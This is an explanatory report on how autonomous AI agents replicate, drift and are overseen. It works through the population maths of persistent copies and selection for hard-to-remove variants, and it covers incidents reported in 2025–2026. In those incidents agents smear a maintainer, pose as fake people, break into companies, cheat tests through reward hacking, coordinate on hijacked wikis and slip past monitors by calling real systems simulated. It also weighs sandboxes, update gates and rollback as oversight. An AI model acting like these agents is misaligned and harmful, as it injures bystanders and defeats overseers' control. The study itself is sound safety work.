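The population grows exponentially if b is larger than d, doubling every ln 2 / (b − d) days, and shrinks if d is larger. For level 3, Qu and colleagues likewise say that an agent persists when it creates copies faster than others take them down. The table shows what happens to 1,000 copies when b is 0.10, so each copy makes another every ten days on average.

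| Share removed per day (d) | Average life of a copy | Change | Copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 days | Doubles in about 14 days | About 20,000 |
| 0.08 | 12.5 days | Doubles in about 35 days | About 3,300 |
| 0.10 | 10 days | Stays the same | 1,000 |
| 0.12 | 8.3 days | Halves in about 35 days | About 300 |

In this example, the population triples if each copy lasts 12.5 days but shrinks by two-thirds if each lasts 8.3 days. Defenders therefore have to remove copies faster than new ones are made, but they don't have to find every copy immediately. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Even if removal followed at once, that would only just hold the population steady.

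Real copying rates could be much higher or lower. In Palisade's tests, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy made another each hour, a single agent would become nearly 17 million within a day, but it would run out of suitable machines long before that. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to have a doubling time of days. If the number of copies doubled every three days with nobody removing them, defenders would have to cut the average life of a copy to less than about 4.3 days to make the population shrink.

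Acting early also helps because small populations can die out by chance. With b = 0.10 and d = 0.05, a population that starts with one agent has a 50% chance (d/b) of eventually dying out. If it starts with ten agents, the chance is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. This assumes that each copy's fate is independent of the others'.

Someone also has to know the copies exist. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an organisation might believe it had shut down its agents while a "shadow population" kept running. For those copies, d would be close to zero until somebody noticed the bill or received a complaint.

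### How persistent agents could spread without a designer

Copies of an agent can diverge because each one can rewrite its memory and instructions, and a new copy may inherit the changes. If a change makes a copy less likely to be removed, copies with that change will become more common, even if no person or agent intended this.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies of an agent, and each makes an average of 0.10 new copies a day. Of these, 990 are ordinary, and people remove 12% of them a day. The other ten happen to run on hosts that are slow to answer complaints, and they carry a note recommending those hosts, so people remove only 8% of them a day. The ordinary group shrinks by about 2% a day while the other grows by about 2%. The total falls for the first 115 days, to about 200, and the defenders appear to be winning. By then the two groups are equal in size, and the total starts to rise as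 the growing group becomes the larger one.

Defenders cause this shift by removing the copies that are easiest to find. The same process could favor copies that send less email, ask their owners fewer questions or disclose less often that they are AI. An agent wouldn't need a desire to survive or a new goal for this to happen, so Qu and colleagues' assumption that the goal stays fixed offers little protection.

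There is no evidence that selection of this kind has happened among agents on the open internet, but some people are trying to set it up. Automaton's makers expect lines of agents that don't create value to go extinct, and Qu and colleagues mention Spore.fun, a project in which agents reproduce and compete. Most such agents depend on issuing memecoins, according to Qu and colleagues, so a change in one platform's policy could remove many of them at once.

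### Reasons for doubt

Most capable agents rely on a company's model. If every copy uses the same account, the company can stop them all by closing it, and the population arithmetic no longer applies. An agent might respond by switching models. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reports that a testing lab saw agents do this without a request from a person. But if the new model also belongs to a company, that company can refuse service too.

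Agents also struggle to earn money. People gave Truth Terminal gifts because it was novel, and iLands agents found few buyers even though they needed only about 23 cents a day. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent could still be profitable in one narrow kind of work, or some of the time. That may be true, but competitors can copy whatever works.

Hosts and payment firms can also turn an agent away, much as ordinary anti-spam measures stopped Tenner. Qu and colleagues answer that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across providers and countries and keep its money in a cryptocurrency wallet. This seems hasty, because by their own condition the number of copies will eventually fall to zero if control raises the rate at which they disappear (d) above the rate at which they appear (b). That is a much weaker requirement than making such agents impossible.

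The developer's financial interests may also make the agents easier to stop. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide an agent's earnings: each copy could keep its own money, all copies could share a wallet with the developer, or each copy could pay the developer a kind of tax. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer could stop the agents by withdrawing the money. A developer who collects profits is also easier to find than one who has abandoned the agents.

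### What open-weight models change

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so the company that made it can't stop an agent from using it, and nobody can withdraw a copy the agent already has. Refusals also offer less protection, because a user can remove a model's safety training with further training. Even without further training, the Qwen models in Palisade's tests refused inconsistently, and different wording could get around the refusals.

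An agent that runs its own model has to pay for the hardware. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. That is at least 100 times what an average iLands agent spends. At $20 a job, the agent would have to sell one or two jobs every day to cover the rent, and more before it could afford a copy. It would also have to find a host that accepted it as a customer. Falling prices will make this easier, but for now an honest agent has a strong reason to keep using a company's model.

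An agent that takes over other people's computers avoids rent and identity checks, so the results on copying matter more for open-weight models than the weak evidence on earnings would suggest. The cheap devices in Anthropic's tests would make theft easier, because many more people own a TV box than a data-centre processor, and few of them check what it is running. Zhou and Freeman point out that nobody could shut down an agent that spread this way from one central point. But its copies would run on other people's machines, and any owner who noticed one would have a reason to remove it.

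## What agents on the live internet have done to people and organisations

Agents have affected strangers online in two settings. Either someone released an agent on purpose, or a company or government institute was testing a model that acted on live systems outside the test. Testers often switch off safeguards that public products have, so tests are poor evidence of how released agents behave.

### An agent attacks the person who rejected its code

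In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed replacing a function in matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, with a slightly faster equivalent. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project had reserved that task for people learning to contribute. The agent then researched Shambaugh, published a 1,100-word article accusing him of prejudice against AI, and posted a link to it under the rejected code. The article contained obvious factual errors. Shambaugh's post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the agent's actions as an attempt to shame him into accepting the change.

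The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to blog often, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages from it. When the agent reported someone's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

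In a statement, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared, although one line reads "I did tell it what to say", apparently with a "not" missing. When people objected, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" but left it running for six days after the article came out.

The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, champion free speech, and not back down or let anyone bully it when it was right. It was also not to be an asshole or leak private information, but everything else was fair game. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone and, as Shambaugh points out, none of the tricks people normally use to get around a model's safety training.

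OpenClaw's default rule that agents ask before making unrequested posts offered little protection here, because the operator had requested a blog in advance and discouraged questions. The agent could therefore treat almost any post as permitted. Those instructions saved the operator time but also removed the step where a person would have seen the article before it was posted.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the article while posing as an AI. The article appeared during 59 hours of continuous activity, and the research and writing happened too fast for a person working by hand. But the operator is anonymous, and the only activity logs are the public ones on GitHub. Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, which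 would have given the operator a motive, though Shambaugh thinks outsiders probably did it.

It's unclear whether the agent had learned to be combative. It could edit its personality file, and the operator doesn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared, so only dated copies of the file could settle the question. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook early on. If it added those lines itself, this would be a case of drift that harmed a bystander. But spelling mistakes in the file, including in the line about free speech, suggest that a person wrote at least part of it.

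### Unwanted kindness from AI Village

Sage started AI Village, a charity fundraising experiment with four agents, in April 2025. Viewers could watch the agents work and, in the early months, chat with them. The agents raised about $2,000, but that total doesn't show what they could have raised alone, because viewers could offer ideas and encouragement as well as donations.

Later goals led the agents to contact people who weren't watching them. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) cites the organisers' finding that four Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors or made-up claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so many of the emails probably reached nobody.

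On Christmas Day 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the goal of doing random acts of kindness. It found an email address for Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, and sent him a thank-you letter about six minutes later. It had already thanked Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who also created programming languages. The email to Pike disclosed that an AI had written it. Pike responded publicly that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

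Adam Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, replied that the organisers had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email. He thought the emails had wasted very little of people's time, but accepted that the organisers should probably have acted when the agents first began writing to charities. Willison objected more to the lack of human review than to the mistakes. He noted that taking away the agents' email accounts wouldn't be enough, because an agent with a browser could register a new account.

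The agents changed because Pike complained publicly and the organisers rewrote their instructions. A stranger without Pike's reputation might have had much less effect.

### Covert persuasion on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could persuade people who didn't know they were dealing with an AI. They ran the test on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

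The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. Some were written under false identities, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to them.

According to the researchers' draft paper, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The comparison is rough because ordinary commenters were not taking part in an experiment and may not have tried as hard to win. Invented personal experience could also have made the AI comments more convincing. Still, the results suggest that a model can change minds on a public forum without readers noticing that it is a model.

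The researchers said a person read every comment before it went up, so the system was not an autonomous agent. The reviewers still let through the false identities, which angered people most.

The forum's moderators objected that its users had not consented and that its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers argued that the question was important and that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible. But the university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

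### Tests that ended in real break-ins

The remaining cases come from tests and internal use of models in 2026. None of these models was learning from the public at the time. Some of OpenAI's agents first misbehaved during training, but their rewards came from task scores. These cases are therefore evidence of what models can do online, but not of what learning from people's feedback would add.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program to find a hidden answer. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and separate from one another.

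*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board that one agent had set up, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. About 700 joined the attack. Most of the others may never have found the board, so the fact that they didn't join doesn't show that they would have refused.

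According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. The Decoder reports that the agents compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

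The incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Four of those runs hit the same company because its name was nearly identical to the fictional target's. Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems ran the software before PyPI removed it about an hour later. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security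 company's database. An internal research model also broke into an unrelated company's systems, but stopped after recognising that the company was real.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a similar incident that the first search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other case as serious.

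### Borrowed websites, fake people and a false tip

Other agents imposed on people without breaking into anything. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German wiki about programming, to exchange tips on cheating in their tests. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message* (Nolan, 2026) reports that outside researchers called the Nightingale collective found more than 15,000 edits by agents. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). When moderators started deleting the pages in June, one agent told the others how to find a backup.

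Days after that report, researchers found traces of agents on more sites. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task involving cancer statistics. The agents also used other people's access keys to get already public data from an FBI crime statistics site. The researchers think these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had allowed them to use the web. The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*, based on Reuters' reporting, describes the activity as closer to spam than to hacking in some respects.

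The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the clearest case of an agent deceiving a particular person. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in which AISI gave seven models open internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The agent's instructions did not call for deception or prohibit it.

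On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). The model filled in a form on a police site, indicating that it might have information about the murder. The site's spam filter caught the tip before any detective saw it, according to *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (Associated Press, 2026).

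Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October, along with a case in which a model submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. The company called the overall impact of such incidents minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### A narrow task with no way out

Investigators found no sign that the models in the break-ins had goals unrelated to their tests. The Hugging Face attack began with an attempt to pass an exam. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exam's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

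The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden answers by cheating. But they had read about the exam online and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found each answer. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were found, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

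The agents often described the attack in their reasoning as unethical or outside their task. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board after it began quickly joined in. One agent hesitated until another posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. A few refused to take part or tried to stop the transfer of private data. The outside instructions that changed the agents' behaviour here came from other agents rather than the public.

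OpenAI's training may have made this behaviour more likely. During a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, attempts to cheat by probing the test system became more common, and training then reinforced them. This is reward hacking, like Composer's broken tool calls, but the agents were much more capable and the consequences for outsiders were much worse.

Giving a model a way to stop can help. Early in its January incident, the Opus 4.6 model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the quit command didn't work. The model tried seven more times before the run ended. Anthropic later reran part of the internal research model's incident with a working way to quit and a promise that quitting would not be penalised. In every rerun, the model quit within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline.

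Some prompts in the AISI test wrongly suggested that there was no permitted solution. That can't explain every case, because agents also went outside the test in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it.

Stating a limit once may not be enough for an agent that runs for a long time. The original run in the Mythos 5 incident had nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic reran it from points shortly before harmful actions and added a reminder about which systems the model was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder.

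With the released agents, the problem was simply that nobody had set the relevant limit. MJ Rathbun's file allowed almost everything, and AI Village had no rule against emailing strangers until Pike complained.

### Treating the real internet as a simulation

Anthropic first explained its incidents by saying that the models had been misled. They had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, so a model that reached a real company might reasonably assume the company was part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values.

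By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also read the evidence in a biased way. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results from the run one at a time, they judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly recognised evidence of a real system after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. It described the security scanners that installed its software as part of a realistic simulation.

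The model's stated view also had little effect on what it did. Anthropic reran the point where Mythos 5 committed to uploading the malicious software and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time. Telling the model outright that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by that route, but in 22% of reruns it then looked for a simulated way to do it.

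The internal research model had looked more reassuring in July because it stopped when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases, so the good outcome may have been mostly luck.

In at least two of the other cases, the agents didn't think they were in a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company. When researchers paused the run and asked if it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that it had none. The Hugging Face agents also knew that their target was real, but AISI hasn't established what its agents believed.

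An ordinary agent on the open internet has less reason to think it is in a simulation, since its operator normally tells it that its work is real. The more general risk is that an agent deep into a task will explain away evidence that it must stop, including signs that it lacks permission.

### Most operators found out late

The operators usually took days or months to recognise what their models had done.

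| Case | When it happened | When the operator recognised it | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 10 July | 20 July | A security alert at OpenAI, after Hugging Face had gone public |
| DseWiki | About two months, including June | Not public | Outside researchers |
| AISI's test | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | AISI's security monitoring |
| Anthropic's break-ins | January, and from April | From 24 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
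| Police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | Anthropic told the police |

OpenAI had warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. By the time OpenAI realised that its models were responsible for the break-in, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

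Software that monitors a model's written reasoning could have helped, but OpenAI wasn't running it on that test. The company says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But when Anthropic tried a new monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor accepted the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated and missed the incident. Anthropic's system for blocking dangerous actions as they happen did reliably catch this kind of behaviour.

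Bystanders can't be relied on to report such incidents. DseWiki's moderators noticed thousands of strange edits, but the two companies that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't detected the break-ins. The Philadelphia police learned about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) quotes the police response that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

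AISI did much better, stopping every run within about an hour of its alert. But the agent had been active for up to three days by then, because the institute relied on general security monitoring and had nobody watching the test live.

### How serious and how common these cases are

The damage so far has been limited, and none of these disclosures describes an injury or a large financial loss. The Hugging Face break-in was the most serious, because hundreds of agents gained deep access to a company that many AI developers depend on. A deleted account or a public attack on someone's character is less serious but still harms a person who never agreed to take part. The email to Pike was mainly an annoyance.

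Ordinary precautions limited the harm in several cases. A maintainer read the code before approving it, PyPI automatically removed the malicious software, and a spam filter caught the police tip. AISI warns that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. A more persuasive agent or a more tired maintainer could have changed the outcome.

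The published counts, six runs out of 141,006, work out to about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how often a model breaks into a real system when it has the chance, because most of those runs may never have reached the internet.

The AISI figures look much worse, but the runs weren't independent. Mythos 5 went outside the test in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (about 3%). One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them, so a single agent's behaviour could have raised the count for several runs.

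Anthropic also simulated the situation to compare models under the same conditions. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That suggests improvement, but the scenarios encouraged the behaviour by making the task impossible within its stated limits. The newer models took harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

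Rates in tests may also be much higher than in public products. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the cybersecurity exam could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. But independent developers who build agents on the same models supply their own software and instructions, so their agents might not get the same protection.

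The number of disclosed cases also depends on who looks for them and who chooses to publish. Anthropic missed the January incident in its first search. OpenAI didn't disclose the wiki incident until Reuters reported it, and outside researchers found the other websites. Hobbyists who run agents at home have less reason to search their logs. The public learned about MJ Rathbun because its target had a blog and wrote about it there.

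## How to oversee a system that changes after it has been tested

Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent as often as every five hours, according to Jackson and colleagues. At that pace, it would release about 1,750 versions a year. An outside evaluation that took three weeks would start on one version and finish about 100 versions later, so its findings would describe a version that customers no longer used. The real numbers are probably lower, because Cursor holds back versions that do clearly worse on its tests.

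Memory changes faster still, and differently for each user. If 10,000 people each have an agent that saves one note a day, the operator is soon running 10,000 different systems, each changing daily even if the model's weights never change. No evaluator could examine each one. Oversight therefore needs safeguards that either hold for every version or run as often as the agent changes.

### Limiting what the agent may do

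An operator can cap an agent's spending, restrict whom it may contact, or withhold tools that delete things. If ordinary software enforces the spending cap, the cap works the same way on every version of the agent, and nobody has to retest it after each update.

A limit that exists only as an instruction is less durable. The agent may be able to edit the file that contains it, and the instruction can also disappear by accident. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a conversation gets too long for the model, the software replaces it with a summary, which may leave out a rule such as "confirm before acting". The paper cites real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions.

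The strictest limit is a sandbox with no way out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the sandbox's configuration, in the tests where Claude broke into real systems. Anthropic's prompts now state which systems are off limits, staff check that the sandbox is sealed, and a classifier blocks escape attempts before they run. The company also asks outside testers to have the model try to break out before the real test, ideally inside a second sandbox. Even a correctly configured sandbox can have an unknown flaw, which is how OpenAI's models got out of theirs.

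An agent whose job is to deal with the public can't work in a sealed sandbox. It needs some freedom to act, and it can do harm with whatever freedom it has. The four AI Village agents that wrote to charities and journalists averaged only five or six emails a day each, which most daily email caps would have allowed.

### Releasing to a few users first

A developer can give a new version to a small group and watch what happens. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes the usual ways to do this: public comparison sites such as LMArena, A/B tests inside a product, and private previews for selected business customers. Previews can reveal problems specific to one line of work that a general test would miss.

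A small release is more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. If a version misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, a trial of 500 conversations has a 39% chance of including an example (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 conversations. Someone also has to recognise the problem when it appears. The users who tried the flattering GPT-4o update before its release, for example, seemed to like it.

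The trial group also leaves out bystanders, since the developer chooses the users but not the people their agents will contact. Some harm also takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. Holding every version for a week would cut the maximum number of versions Cursor could release from 1,750 a year to 52, but would still miss a security hole that nobody finds for a month.

### Choosing which feedback may teach it

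Labeling feedback with its source and capping each person's influence on the agent help against hostile feedback. Honest feedback can also mislead the agent if people see some kinds of mistakes but not others.

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated this with a lender's agent that flagged suspicious customers. Partway through, the rules changed so that negative press coverage alone no longer justified a flag. Staff reviewed every customer the agent flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so they saw all the false alarms and few of the misses. Software then proposed changes to the agent and kept those that reduced the visible errors.

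An agent can make fewer visible errors by no longer flagging people. By the end, the agent's false alarms were as low as they could be, but it missed an average of 79.7% of the customers it should have flagged, even though nobody had given dishonest feedback.

The operator can reduce this problem by checking a random sample of cases that nobody complained about, though finding rare mistakes requires a large sample. If 2% of 1,000 cleared cases were cleared wrongly, checking 5% of them, or 50 cases, would find one mistake on average. The operator of a public agent could similarly ask some of the strangers the agent contacted what they thought, including those who never replied.

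### Testing every update

Akhtyamov's remedy was a gate, a program that tests each proposed change on past cases whose correct answers are known. The change must pass two checks. First, it has to reduce the type of error it was meant to fix by more than chance would explain:

g − 1.96 × SE > 0, where g = (b − c) / n

Here b is the number of past cases the change fixes, c is the number it newly gets wrong, and n is the number in which that type of error could occur. SE is the standard error, a measure of how much g could vary by chance. Second, the changed version may get wrong no more than 0.5% of the cases the current version gets right.

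In one run, the software proposed that the agent stop flagging people on official sanctions-style lists. The change removed 287 false alarms and added 4 among 4,561 cases, so g was 283 / 4,561, or 6.2 percentage points. That easily passed the first check, but the change would also have reversed 864 of the 6,696 decisions the agent was getting right (12.9%), so the gate rejected it.

The table shows the results for the change in the press coverage rule. "Extra errors" is how many more errors the agent made while adapting than it would have made with the correct rule from the start.

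| How the agent adapted | False alarms | Missed cases | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 36.9% | 1.8% | 780 |
| An engineer fixed it after 2,000 cases | 2.0% | 1.8% | 455 |
| Automatic changes, no gate | 2.0% | 79.7% | 940 |
| Automatic changes with the gate | 2.0% | 1.8% | 236 |

Across 90 runs with several kinds of rule change, the gate accepted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of the 144 made the agent worse on a separate set of past cases. Without the gate, the system accepted 550 changes, of which 309 were harmful. The separate cases closely resembled the ones the gate used, which makes its perfect record less impressive. The simulation also contained no language model. A simple program proposed the changes from a list that included the right answer.

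The gate could also be too strict. In the hardest setting, it rejected exactly the right change 24 times, and the agent recovered in only five of ten runs. Raising the allowance from 0.5% to 1% let the agent recover in all ten.

More fundamentally, the gate needs correct answers. When Akhtyamov gave the gate answers based on the old rule, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly right. A person had to write down the new rule before the software could adapt to it. A lender can do that, but nobody has a similar answer key for whether an email to a stranger was considerate.

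Frequent updates also give tests more chances to miss a harmful version. If 1% of Cursor's 1,750 possible versions were harmful and its tests caught 95% of those, about one harmful version would still reach users each year. Small losses can accumulate too. If each update broke 0.5% of the remaining cases that the original version got right, only 61% of those cases would still work after 100 updates, even though every update had passed its tests. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline, as well as with the version before it, would reveal the decline.

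The choice of safety test also matters. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models alike. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The benchmarks covered different kinds of risk, so some disagreement is natural, but a developer who used only one could easily release a version that would have failed another.

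### Repeating the tests with the agent's memory included

A test of a new checkpoint with an empty memory misses what the agent has learned from its own experience. Shao and colleagues' coding agent, for example, refused far fewer malware requests once it had stored its own strategies. To catch this, an operator can copy the running agent into a sandbox, along with its notes, instructions and tools, and give the copy harmful requests. The operator then deletes the copy so the running agent doesn't remember the test.

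The length of what an agent reads can affect its behavior as much as the content does. Li and colleagues cite a study in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% once their input exceeded 100,000 tokens. An agent may reach that length after a few hours of work, while a typical safety test is much shorter.

An operator with 10,000 users, each with their own agent, would take almost two years to test every agent at 100 a week. It would make sense to start with the agents whose memories had changed most. The memories also contain private information, so users would have to accept that someone might read it. A test that doesn't mention invoices will miss a planted memory that becomes active only when the owner mentions them.

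Operators would probably have to write many of these tests themselves. Li and colleagues examined 40 benchmarks and found that they focus on attacks and harmful requests from outside and test much less for problems that develop within the agent.

### Watching for changes in behaviour

Monitoring compares what an agent does now with what it did before, for example how often it asks permission, writes to strangers or gives refunds. It can reveal patterns that no single user would notice, such as Composer's growing tendency to ask questions instead of editing code.

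Monitoring alone can't show whether a change is bad. If an agent suddenly gives more refunds, it may have learned that refunds earn good ratings, or the shop may have sold a faulty batch of shoes. Behaviour may also change unsteadily. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a study of groups of agents whose performance declined unevenly, a pattern that current monitoring isn't designed to detect.

Someone also has to act on the alerts. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, including some that let a model earn rewards by cheating. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now making it harder to dismiss a flag.

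### What rollback can and can't restore

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also earning a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, then changed the training tasks because the earlier version could otherwise have learned the same habits again.

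This rollback happened before release, so no customers were affected. After release, the developer first has to work out which version to restore. If a fault appeared somewhere in the last 100 versions and persisted, the developer can find the version where it began in seven tests by testing the middle one and halving the range each time. The developer also has to roll back the agent's memory separately, because an old checkpoint will still read notes saved after it was made.

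Neither kind of rollback changes anything outside the agent. Recipients have already read the emails it sent. A shop may refund a mistaken order, but nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment. People who believed something false that the agent told them will usually go on believing it, since they don't know that the developer has withdrawn that version. Li and colleagues point out that a filter can stop a harmful sentence from reaching anyone but can't undo an action.

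Repairing those effects means finding the people affected and correcting the error, refunding the money or apologising. The operator can do this only with a record of what the agent did and which version did it. Akhtyamov's system helps identify the version by recording each proposed change before it takes effect. Each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so the operator can tell if entries have been deleted or reordered. The operator also needs to notice errors quickly, because an agent that sends 20 bad emails a day will have sent 200 by the end of the tenth day.

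### Freezing the agent instead

Freezing an agent's weights and clearing its memory after each task would make much of this work unnecessary. An outside evaluator could spend three weeks testing the agent, and the findings would still apply at the end.

How much performance an operator loses by turning off learning depends on the kind of learning. Live training improved Cursor's Composer only slightly, so freezing its weights would have lost little. Memory seems more valuable, since it raised success rates far more in Mirtaheri and colleagues' tests. These results come from very different settings, but they suggest that an operator who wants only one kind of learning should usually keep memory.

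A frozen agent also repeats its mistakes. It wouldn't retain a stranger's request not to write again, or adjust when a rule changed. The lender's agent that didn't adapt flagged 36.9% of the customers it should have cleared.

Freezing an agent also doesn't make it safe. The models that broke into companies during tests weren't learning from anyone at the time. An operator may not be able to freeze an agent that runs on someone else's model, because the developer can update the model while the operator's files stay the same.

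There are options in between. Akhtyamov proposes fixing the weights and letting only the instructions, the tool settings and the arrangement of steps change, since people can read, compare and reverse those changes. Such an agent can't learn anything that its instructions can't express, which he considers a fair price in a regulated business. A developer could also release new weights once a month. That would leave time for a three-week evaluation of each version, and users would wait a few weeks for improvements. In the simulation, the engineer who fixed the agent after a delay got the same final accuracy as the automatic system, with about twice as many errors on the way. (The length of the delay was an assumption.)

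### Human approval and its limits

Another common safeguard is to have a person approve the agent's actions before it takes them. This is the only safeguard that can stop a harmful action nobody anticipated, provided the person is paying attention.

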